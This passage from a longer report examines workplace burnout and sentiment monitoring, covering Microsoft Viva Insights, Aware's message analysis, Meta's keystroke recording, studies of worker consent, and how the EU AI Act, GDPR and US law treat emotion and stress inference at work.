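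A single aggregate figure can sometimes reveal what one person did. Viva Insights shows people what share of recipients opened an email they sent to five or more colleagues. It never displays exactly 0% or 100%, since either would reveal what every recipient did. But if an email goes to five people, four reply, and the open rate is 80%, the sender knows that the fifth has not opened it.

Microsoft's other protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a figure so that it would look much the same with or without any one person's data. In a common version, the typical size of the noise in an average is:

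$$b = \frac{C}{n\varepsilon}$$

Here *C* is the highest value one person can have, *n* is the number of people, and *ε* sets how strict the protection is (smaller is stricter). If evening work is capped at 20 hours and *ε* is 1, the noise is typically 4 hours for a team of five and 0.2 hours for a department of 100. A true average of 5 hours in the small team could easily appear as 1 or 9, so noise strong enough to hide Tom's hours would also hide most of what the manager wants to know. If the program draws new noise every week, averaging 16 weekly reports reduces the noise to about a quarter.

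Microsoft's privacy page for Viva states that managers can't use the product to learn anything about a specific person. Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, written for an older version of the product, makes the more careful claim that nobody can establish an individual's activity "with certainty". The second claim is easier to believe, but a manager who is 90% sure that an employee is struggling could still give a project to someone else. Neither page gives a value for *ε*, so customers can't tell from them how much protection they are getting.

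### Aware and the mood of workplace chat

Microsoft's dashboards count messages, whereas software from the American company Aware also analyses their content. Field's 2024 CNBC report, *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, described how the software reads messages in Slack, Teams and similar programs and rates their sentiment and toxicity. Aware's database held about 6.5 billion messages from more than three million employees, and the company confirmed that it trains its models on customers' data.

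Of the listed customers, only Delta told CNBC that it used Aware to follow employees' sentiment. AstraZeneca said it used a separate search product but not the sentiment analysis, and Walmart, Starbucks and several others did not reply. Aware said about 80% of its business was in governance, risk and compliance.

Jeff Schumann, Aware's chief executive, presented the sentiment analysis as a faster alternative to an annual staff survey. The models take about two weeks to learn what is normal at a company. After that, a customer might see that employees over 40 in one region dislike a new policy because of its cost. An average over thousands of messages could well detect a reaction like that, even if the software misreads many of them. It seems much less likely to detect burnout. In the Finnish software team that Kuutila and colleagues followed, no measure based on words or emojis predicted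 stress. Two weeks is also a short time to learn what is normal, and a company that starts during layoffs would get an unusually negative baseline.

Schumann said the sentiment analysis can't display names. Aware's search product can display them when a message breaks a rule the customer has set, such as one on violent threats. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, called the idea that anonymous or aggregated data solves the privacy problem "entirely debunked". Kak also worried about what people would stop saying at work. Schumann replied that the models make no decisions about discipline and only help investigators find messages.

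It has since become less clear that data on mood is kept separate from employees' names. The security company Mimecast bought Aware in August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Mimecast offers the search product for HR investigations, and its datasheet lists filters for individual users and for negative, positive or neutral sentiment (Mimecast, 2024). Someone using both filters could presumably pull up one engineer's negative messages. The datasheet gives no error rate for the sentiment filter, and errors matter more in a search on one person than in an average over thousands.

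### Recording staff to train or promote AI

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on their work computers, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). The stated purpose of this contested plan was to collect examples of people using computers and train AI agents to do the same, not to monitor wellbeing. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop.

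More than 1,500 employees signed a petition. In June, Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing the BBC). Hale (2026, *'We have heard your concerns'*) doubted that Meta would grant every request. Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

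Meta said it would not use the data for anything else. Employees had to trust the company on this in the same spring that it cut about a tenth of its workforce. The Zurich team had tried to estimate stress from keystrokes and mouse movements too, so Meta could have tried the same without collecting anything new. The estimates would probably have been poor, because the Zurich models could predict little at real desks, but an employer might use them anyway.

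Companies also record how much their staff use AI. In 2025 Microsoft replaced its older reports for managers with a new set on how widely a team had adopted Copilot and what effect it was having. According to Microsoft's *Manager insights now in Viva Insights web app* (2025), managers with ten or more team members would get access by default unless the company had already chosen its own settings. *Manager role license requirement update for team views* (2026) announced that managers would no longer need a licence for these reports. The stated purpose is again adoption of the product. But a chart of who has adopted AI could add to the strain on developers who feel pressure to use it, which Feng and colleagues' survey counted among developers' job demands.

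### What workers accept and what they refuse

Das Swain and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Power or Punishment*, interviewed 28 information workers about hypothetical systems that estimate performance and wellbeing from passively collected data. They analysed the answers using contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that fit the setting where people gave it. For example, a developer may tell a doctor about poor sleep but object if a manager finds out. Participants judged the systems by how these might affect their jobs, the boundary between work and home, and their freedom to arrange their own day. They could imagine sharing results with selected people if they could negotiate the algorithm's inferences about them.

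That condition is hard to meet when a model infers from 14 weighted signals that an engineer is "disengaged". The engineer could dispute a count of night-time alerts by checking the log, but has no similar record to check the inference against.

In a follow-up, *Sensible and Sensitive AI for Worker Wellbeing* (2024), Das Swain and colleagues had information workers rate descriptions of systems in an online experiment. The systems differed in what they recorded, what they inferred and who received the result. People were more willing to accept recordings of physical activity or time spent on digital devices than anything involving cameras. They accepted analysis of their language only if it was restricted to work. They preferred insights into their mental wellbeing to insights into their performance, but resisted systems that automatically passed the results on.

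The remote Microsoft workers studied by Morshed and colleagues also liked the webcam least. They had the sensors running on their own computers, so their response suggests that the dislike of cameras is not just a reaction to short descriptions.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) found much stronger resistance in *Emotion AI at Work*, an interview study with 15 American workers. Participants considered software that infers emotions a deep violation of privacy. The researchers argue for a right to "emotional privacy", which would protect what people feel as well as what they say. This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which workers preferred insights into their mental wellbeing. The most likely explanation is that people like to learn about themselves but don't like their employer to learn the same thing. Fifteen interviews can't show how common either view is, but they can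 reveal reasons that a rating scale would miss.

Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) held six focus groups with 15 people in different roles for *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, using a hypothetical wellbeing product to start the discussion. They hold that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They conclude that workers are vulnerable to "meaningless" consent because the employer's power over them makes it hard to refuse.

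Meta's programme would have failed this standard in several ways. Employees could not opt out, so their consent was not freely given. A half-hour pause gave them only a very limited way to withdraw it, and removing someone's data from a model already trained on it is difficult. The programme did best on specificity because Meta named a single purpose, but employees could not check that the company kept to it.

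Disagreement about the purpose of wellbeing monitoring can cause trouble even when everyone means well. For *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) showed storyboards to 33 people who set policy in organisations, build AI, or would have their data collected by such systems. Participants expected harm from vague or conflicting ideas of what "wellbeing" means, the limits of the sensors, and naive assumptions about relationships at work. For example, if a company treats fewer sick days as a sign of wellbeing, a developer who comes to work exhausted instead of taking sick leave improves the figure.

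Both studies came partly from Microsoft's research division, so the company almost certainly knew about the objections. Both are also limited because people were reacting to products they had not used day to day. Real users might get used to a system and stop minding it, or find it worse than they imagined.

### From wellbeing to appraisal

Workers' main fear about wellbeing data is that it will affect their jobs. This fear has some basis, because employers have used other data for purposes it wasn't collected for, a practice known as function creep. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. The bank Barclays introduced software that tracked how long staff worked at their desks. At first the bank's leaders saw only anonymous figures, but later the software could track individuals. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses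 used handheld scanners to handle parcels, and the company later used the scans to measure the workers. The French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for this.

Managers at the clothing company H&M in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health, time off and family problems and used them in decisions about their jobs. This is the closest case to burnout detection, although it involved no sensors. The practice came to light when the files accidentally became visible to others in the company, and a German regulator fined H&M €35.3 million. A manager may ask how someone is coping out of kindness, but the recorded answer can harm that person if it is later used to decide on a promotion.

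Wellbeing data could also end up with the security department. Companies try to detect insider threats, meaning staff who damage or leak company property on purpose or by mistake. Gelman and colleagues list warning signs from earlier research, including resentment towards the organisation, stress, inattention and fatigue. Burnout detectors look for several of the same signs. If a company already has a monthly disengagement score for every engineer, its security team has an obvious reason to ask for it, and the engineer who most needs a lighter workload might have their access to the code restricted instead. Gelman and colleagues want security tools to make better use of psychological indicators, but only work-related ones, excluding personality traits.

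The surest protection is to keep the scores on a device that the worker controls, because an employer can't reuse data it doesn't have. Such an arrangement could even allow company-wide statistics. Suppose each developer's app sends the company a yes or no every quarter. Half the time, at random, it sends the truth about whether the score is high, and otherwise it sends the result of a coin toss. If a share *p* of developers have high scores, the expected share of yes answers is:

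$$q = 0.5p + 0.25$$

If 80 of 200 developers send a yes, *q* is 0.40 and the company can estimate *p* as 0.30. A yes from one person proves little, because only about 56% of those who send one would have a high score. The company's estimate would usually be within about 12 percentage points of the truth. For a team of six, the margin would be nearly 70 points, so a manager can't learn anything about a small team this way. If the app tosses a new coin every quarter, a long run of yes answers from the same person will gradually reveal their high score.

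Keeping data on a device doesn't remove the social pressure to share it. A manager can still ask an engineer to show the app in a one-to-one meeting, and might take a refusal as a sign of stress. It also matters who owns the laptop, because Bosworth's refusal to allow opting out applied specifically to work machines.

An outside company could hold the data instead of the employer and release only what a contract permits. Employees might answer more honestly if HR couldn't see their answers. But the employer pays the outside company and can ask for different terms later, and the company can be sold. When a security company bought Aware, the employees whose messages Aware had analysed had no say.

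### Errors that affect some groups more

A detector with an acceptable overall error rate can still wrongly flag one group more often than another. Suppose a company has 200 developers without burnout, of whom 160 write in their first language and 40 in their second. A text detector wrongly flags 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, perhaps because short, plain sentences raise its burnout score. That makes 16 false alarms in the first group and 10 in the second. The overall false alarm rate is only 13%, but the developers writing in a second language, who are a fifth of the 200, get 38% of the false alarms.

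Comparing people only with their own past helps here, because someone who has always written short sentences will not stand out. But it doesn't help people whose circumstances change for harmless reasons. For example, a developer who moves some work to the evening after returning from parental leave will look like someone in trouble.

Reporting only on groups would protect individuals from a false label, but the error would not average out within a group. A team made up mostly of second-language writers would appear more exhausted than it is, and its manager might have to explain why. To find such errors, the company would have to compare the detector's results with questionnaires separately for each group, which means collecting data on people's first language, disabilities or family situation. A company might reasonably hesitate to do that for a tool that is supposed to protect privacy.

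Employers can also switch from group reporting to individual reporting. Barclays used an anonymous version before a non-anonymous one. Group reports are safest when the supplier deletes each worker's figures after computing the average, but then nobody can check the average later.

### Cheerfulness as part of the job

People who know that software is rating their mood can change the feelings they display. Roemmich and colleagues describe this as emotional labour, which means displaying the feelings a job requires, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. They found that software that infers emotions may enforce such expectations, and that workers may also display false feelings to keep their real ones private. A developer could, for example, add a friendly line to every code review or ask an AI assistant to make a tired message sound keen.

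Pretending to be fine takes effort, so this kind of system could add to the exhaustion it is meant to detect. None of the studies described here measured that effect. Researchers could test it fairly easily by telling one group of volunteers, but not another, that software was rating the tone of their messages, then comparing how tired the two groups felt after a month. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

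Masking, or hiding signs of distress, also makes a detector less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have burnout, and a detector flags 70% of them and 20% of the others. That makes 14 correct flags and 16 false alarms. If 10 of the 20 mask so well that the detector flags them at the same 20% rate as their healthy colleagues, correct flags fall to 9, while false alarms stay at 16.

| | Nobody masks | Half of those with burnout mask |
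|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| False alarms | 16 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 36% |
| All flags | 30 | 25 |

The company would see the number of flags fall from 30 to 25 and might conclude that wellbeing was improving. Chowdhary and colleagues make the related point that consent given under pressure makes the data less useful. People have the most reason to mask signs of stress when they fear for their jobs, which is probably when many of them are under the most strain.

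Staff will stop masking only if they believe the score can't hurt them, and a promise from management may not be enough. A union agreement could be more convincing. It could ban using the data in appraisals and dismissals, let staff representatives check who has opened which report, and require their approval for any changes. Legal rights to such an agreement differ between countries, and many software companies have no union. The petition at Meta shows that engineers can win concessions without a union, although stopping the recording also took a leak.

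An agreement would also have to cover the supplier's updates. When Microsoft moved managers to the Copilot reports in 2025, it told administrators they did not need to do anything. A works agreement that approved the old reports by name could have been out of date within weeks, and the staff representatives might not have noticed.

Finally, each worker could have a right to refuse. This protects people best if the system is off until they turn it on, and if nobody can see who has done so. In a team of six, a manager who gets a report on five people knows that someone declined and may guess who. Refusals also change the results. If two exhausted developers in a team of ten decline and eight contented ones take part, the report describes a contented team. The company can't correct for this without learning something about the two that they have a right to withhold.

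## The European ban on emotion recognition at work, and what other laws allow

Workers in the European Union have some legal protection beyond an employer's promise or a union agreement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most alone. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved guidelines on it two days later, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025).

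The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. Authorities have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Large companies face the higher of the two and small ones the lower. A company with worldwide turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with turnover of €5 million up to €350,000.

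### How the ban depends on biometric data

The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f), which sets out the ban, does not contain the word "biometric", but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data "for consistency reasons".

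Under the AI Act, biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and they don't have to identify anyone. The European Commission includes heartbeats, brain waves, eye movements, voice, gait and keystrokes. The ban therefore covers a system that infers emotions from someone's "way of typing", but not one that infers them from written text.

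Under the European ban, an employer's software may not estimate a developer's mood from the rhythm of their keystrokes or a two-second pause before they type. The ban doesn't cover the words themselves, so it wouldn't stop the software from estimating mood from the text of a team chat message such as "fine, I'll fix it tonight".

The European Commission calls its guidelines "non-binding" and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could read Article 5(1)(f) literally and extend the ban to inferring emotions from text, but that seems unlikely because the Act's own explanation of the ban refers to inferring them from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also treats the ban as limited to such data.

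The Commission reads the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, so inferring intentions seems to fall outside it. A program that used typing patterns to predict who was planning to resign would be illegal on the Commission's reading and possibly legal on the Forum's, although workers might well find it more threatening than a mood score.

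### Is burnout an emotion?

Under the Act, emotions do not include "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Using a camera to detect that a lorry driver is falling asleep is therefore not emotion recognition. Since exhaustion is the central dimension of burnout, a company could try to argue that its burnout detector measures only fatigue.

The European Commission implies that detecting burnout from biometric data counts as inferring emotions. It writes that "an AI system intended to detect burnout or depression at the workplace" would not qualify for the medical or safety exception and "would remain prohibited", and a system needs an exception only if the ban covers it. The Commission also rules out general monitoring of stress levels. It does not explain why detecting burnout counts as inferring emotions, and a company that wanted to challenge the guidelines would probably begin with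 that point.

Of the three scores in the smartwatch study by Dei Rossi and colleagues, physical fatigue looks like a permitted physical state, emotional exhaustion looks like a banned inference, and cognitive weariness could be either. The models could not detect emotional exhaustion, so a company could drop that score without losing a working feature. But if it then used the fatigue score to find people with burnout, a regulator could reasonably judge the score by that purpose rather than by its label. The Commission similarly says that companies can't avoid the ban by claiming to detect an angry attitude instead of anger.

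### Medical and safety reasons

The exception is narrow. According to the European Commission, therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules. A system that helps an autistic employee recognise colleagues' emotions could qualify, but a general wellbeing programme could not, even if the company meant well.

Safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer might monitor stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but could not use the data to judge their performance. Few software developers do work like this. An exhausted engineer who repairs a bank's payment system at night may lose the bank a lot of money, but that is not a safety reason. The case for monitoring is stronger for an engineer who maintains a hospital's emergency systems, but the employer would still have to check whether something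 less intrusive would work. Limiting how many nights in a row the engineer works is less intrusive than a wristband, and it doesn't depend on a classifier that did barely better than guessing in Girardi and colleagues' field study.

A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Girardi and colleagues could probably repeat their study at Dutch companies today, as long as the results stayed with the researchers, but the companies could not buy the classifier afterwards and use it on their staff.

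The law is less clear on whether an employer may provide a stress app whose results only the worker can see. The European Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources (HR) staff and can't affect the person's job. The app that the Zurich team hopes to build, which would estimate stress from typing and mouse movements, could fit this description. But the ban on general stress monitoring has no stated exception for private results. A developer who buys a watch and wears it to work is much safer legally, because the Act does not regulate people's purely personal use of AI.

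### Six systems under the Act

A system that is not banned may still be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or that allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The table shows how both rules apply to the kinds of systems described in earlier sections, assuming an employer in the EU runs them.

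| System | Banned? | High-risk as worker monitoring? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband that estimates stress or mood | Yes | The ban takes priority | Bands that estimate only physical fatigue; results only the wearer sees |
| Typing and mouse dynamics used to estimate stress | Yes | The ban takes priority | Results only the worker sees |
| Sentiment in chat messages | No, on the Commission's reading | Probably, if it scores named workers | Whether a court would extend the ban to text |
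| Burnout score from GitHub timestamps | No | Probably, if it scores named developers | Whether a health purpose exempts it |
| On-call workload score | No | Probably, if it rates engineers or helps choose who works | Whether a fixed formula counts as AI |
| Voluntary questionnaire with a simple total | No | No | Little, unless AI uses the answers to rate staff |

The answers in the third column rely largely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so details could still change.

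The European Commission's draft interprets monitoring broadly. Systematic monitoring is enough even if it does not affect anyone's pay or hours, and "behaviour" includes punctuality and how people interact with colleagues. BurnRiSc, the GitHub-based score, counts late work, code reviews and the tone of comments, so an employer that used it on its own developers would have trouble arguing that it was not monitoring their behaviour. Rootly sensibly suggests that managers discuss scores with engineers in person, but having a human make the final decision would not change the tool's classification.

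Using on-call scores to help set the rota may also make a system high-risk. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a scheduler that assigns shifts, rest periods and on-call windows using data such as punctuality and how often workers decline shifts. Rootly's connector, which recommends "safe replacements" for engineers at risk, also uses individual data to suggest who should work. A program that used only workers' availability would fall outside this category.

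The Act has an exemption for systems on the list that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that profiling covers any automated evaluation of someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour, and says this matters for monitoring tools that use behavioural scoring. A burnout score for a named engineer is almost certainly profiling. A report that only collects attendance records for managers, without scoring or flagging anyone, can still use the exemption.

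Two other exclusions may apply to some tools. The European Commission would leave out systems that support workers in their tasks and alert only them, provided the design does not push them to produce more. It would also leave out systems used "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons. A company might claim that its burnout score exists only to protect health, but that would stop being true once a manager used the score to assign a project. The Commission may reject the claim even without such use, given its strict view of wellbeing monitoring under the ban.

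A simpler argument is that some of these tools are not AI. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people. A program that counts alerts between midnight and 6 a.m. fits that description. The first version of Rootly's score arguably did too, since it added three numbers with fixed weights. BurnRiSc would be much harder to exclude because it uses weights fitted to data and a language model that compares sentences. This distinction gives companies a reason to prefer a simple count, which would be good, but it also exempts a badly designed formula that labels a named engineer "Immediate action".

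Open-source projects are harder to classify. The European Commission says the ban on emotion recognition covers volunteers, so a foundation couldn't give its maintainers stress-sensing wristbands and collect the results. But the rule on monitoring workers applies to people in work-related contractual relationships, and many maintainers have no contract. A foundation that ran BurnRiSc on them might have fewer duties under the AI Act than a company that ran it on employees.

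### When the high-risk duties begin

Companies do not have to meet the main high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include AI used in employment, as the National Law Review confirms. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

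From then on, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The employer will have to assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The accuracy requirement could matter most if authorities enforce it seriously. An authority could, for example, ask Rootly for evidence that its risk bands reflect actual risk.

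Some systems may avoid these duties for years. The European Union lets suppliers keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without new obligations, until its design changes significantly. A company that releases a workload score in November 2027 therefore has an advantage over one that releases the same score a month later. But software rarely stays the same for long. Within eight months, Rootly replaced its three burnout dimensions with two kinds of overwork risk, which would presumably count as a significant change.

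The delay did not cover the ban or the separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. That duty still matters for the few systems that the medical or safety exception allows.

### Why reading a pulse is banned and reading messages is not

An employer may be allowed to analyse a developer's chat messages but not their pulse, even though a message can contain far more private information. It may mention a divorce, a diagnosis or a quarrel with the manager who later sees the sentiment score.

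There are reasons to treat bodily signals differently from written words. People choose what they write, but they can't decide how much to sweat, and they may not even know what a sensor has picked up. They can still keep a feeling to themselves if their company bans swearing in chat, but not if it scores their heartbeats.

However, lawmakers' reasons for the ban apply almost as well to text. According to the European Commission, these include the limited reliability of emotion recognition, differences in how people express emotions, the risk of discrimination, and employers' power over workers. Text analysis can be just as unreliable, as Kuutila and colleagues found with chat messages, and may be unfair to second-language writers. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists text alongside video, audio and physiological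 data as a common input for emotion recognition. An engineer wrongly labelled as disengaged suffers the same harm whichever input produced the label.

The distinction is also easy to get around. The European Commission says that an AI system may not infer a team's emotional tone from voices and images in video calls. But an employer could have software transcribe the call and analyse the words, because on the Commission's reading the transcript is no longer biometric data. The transcript would lose the tone of voice but keep most of what people said. Writing style is a doubtful case, because researchers can sometimes identify an author by vocabulary and sentence length. These are arguably behavioural characteristics too, though the Commission's treatment of text suggests that it would not count them.

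Other European law limits this freedom. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's privacy, because its courts had not checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. An employer can therefore break the law by reading messages even without using AI.

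### Inferred stress as health data

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, and the European Union restated this in the 2026 amendments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the more important restriction for now on sentiment analysis of chat and on burnout scores based on GitHub data.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about a person's physical or mental health unless a listed exception applies. The data don't have to come from a doctor. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice decided that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else, because a probable link to the customer's health was enough. By this reasoning, an employer that turns commit times into a burnout score very likely creates health data, although the commit times alone are not health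 data.

A company would struggle to argue that a score meant to show who needs help is unrelated to health. The World Health Organization does not class burnout as a medical condition, but information about mental health need not be a diagnosis. A company that argued the score is often wrong would be admitting that the product is unreliable, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

The AI Act treats a pulse as biometric data. The GDPR's definition of biometric data, as the European Commission notes, covers only data that can identify someone or confirm their identity. A stress wristband isn't meant to do either, so the GDPR protects its readings as health data instead.

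Employers often justify handling staff data by their "legitimate interests", but Article 9 does not list these as an exception. It does list explicit consent, though a signed form may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can consent freely, because they depend on the employer. Chowdhary and colleagues' focus groups led to much the same conclusion. The European Commission says in a footnote that employers who use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons will also need consent under data protection law, yet their staff can seldom validly give it.

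The exception for occupational medicine is a better option. Article 9 allows the use of health data to assess whether someone is fit for work if a professional bound by secrecy is responsible for that use. The questionnaire and consultation at the Dutch hospital could fit this exception, with the physician seeing the answers and the manager receiving at most advice on the workload. Rootly's dashboard for managers is much harder to fit into it.

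Before using a burnout detector, the employer would almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. Regulators use nine warning signs, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. A burnout detector has five: it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses sensitive data, combines data from several sources and concerns employees, whom regulators regard as vulnerable because of the imbalance of power. The employer would also have to assess whether a questionnaire could achieve the same purpose, which it probably could in many companies.

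The GDPR leaves much of workplace privacy to the member states, as Gelman and colleagues note, so national employment law adds conditions. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, has to agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives staff more influence than individual consent forms do, since a council can refuse without singling anyone out. Agreements between employers and works councils must still respect the GDPR's basic rules, including Article 9, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

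The H&M case shows how a regulator applies these principles when managers check on staff. The Hamburg data protection authority fined the company over notes on employees, some of which came from "welcome back" talks after holidays and sick leave. Managers recorded symptoms, diagnoses and religious beliefs, and up to 50 managers could read some of the notes. The talks themselves were ordinary good management, but a manager who checks on a developer the system has flagged and types the reply into a dashboard could be creating the same kind of record.

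### What American law restricts

The United States has no federal ban like Article 5(1)(f). The closest federal limit is in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars employers from requiring employees to have a medical examination, or asking them questions likely to reveal a disability, unless this is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". Voluntary health programmes are an exception, but the employer must keep the results confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

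Unlike the AI Act, the ADA therefore draws the line at whether an employer is conducting a medical examination or asking about a disability. It matters little whether the information comes from the body or from words. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company gave employees seeking promotion a long psychological test. The company said it used the test to measure personality, but a federal appeals court treated it as a medical examination because its design could reveal mental illness.

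A compulsory burnout questionnaire could raise the same problem, especially if it asked about depression or medication. Questions about workload and tiredness are safer, since an employer may generally ask how someone is doing. Under the AI Act, a questionnaire is the least restricted of the six systems, but in the United States, requiring developers to answer one may be legally riskier than analysing their commits, which involves no questions or medical test. Making the questionnaire voluntary would remove most of the risk.

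Wristbands are more likely to count as medical examinations. In December 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA at work, published a fact sheet on wearables. The agency warned that using a device to collect data on an employee's physical or mental condition, such as heart rate, could be a medical examination under the ADA. It also warned against drawing conclusions from readings that may be less accurate for some groups. The fact sheet never had the force of law, and the agency appears to have removed it from its website after the change of administration in January 2025. The ADA did not change, so an employer that relied on the removal would take a considerable risk.

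Most US rules on surveillance come from the states. Gelman and colleagues count 28 states with workplace privacy laws and call the result a patchwork. New York requires employers to give advance notice of electronic monitoring. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, under which an employee successfully sued the restaurant chain White Castle over its use of fingerprints. That law covers identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, but not pulse or typing rhythm. It might therefore apply to software that estimates stress from a developer's face, but it would not apply to a wristband that measures pulse.

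Two newer sets of rules come closer to covering burnout detection. Maine's 2026 surveillance act requires employers to tell staff whether and how they monitor them, what data they collect and why, according to Gelman and colleagues. Employers must also mention the monitoring in job interviews, and can be fined if they don't comply. The act limits surveillance in employees' homes, which matters for developers who work remotely. California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 requiring larger companies to assess the risks before they use automated systems to infer an employee's health, behaviour or performance from systematic observation. That description fits burnout detectors almost exactly, whether they use heartbeat data or code commits.

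Neither state prohibits the inference itself. If a company gave its developers in Maine and Berlin the same stress-sensing wristband and showed the results to their managers, in Maine it would have to explain the monitoring and make sure that wearing the band was voluntary or justified under the ADA. In Berlin it would have to switch off the stress score, because the AI Act applies to companies from outside the EU when people use their systems' results inside it.
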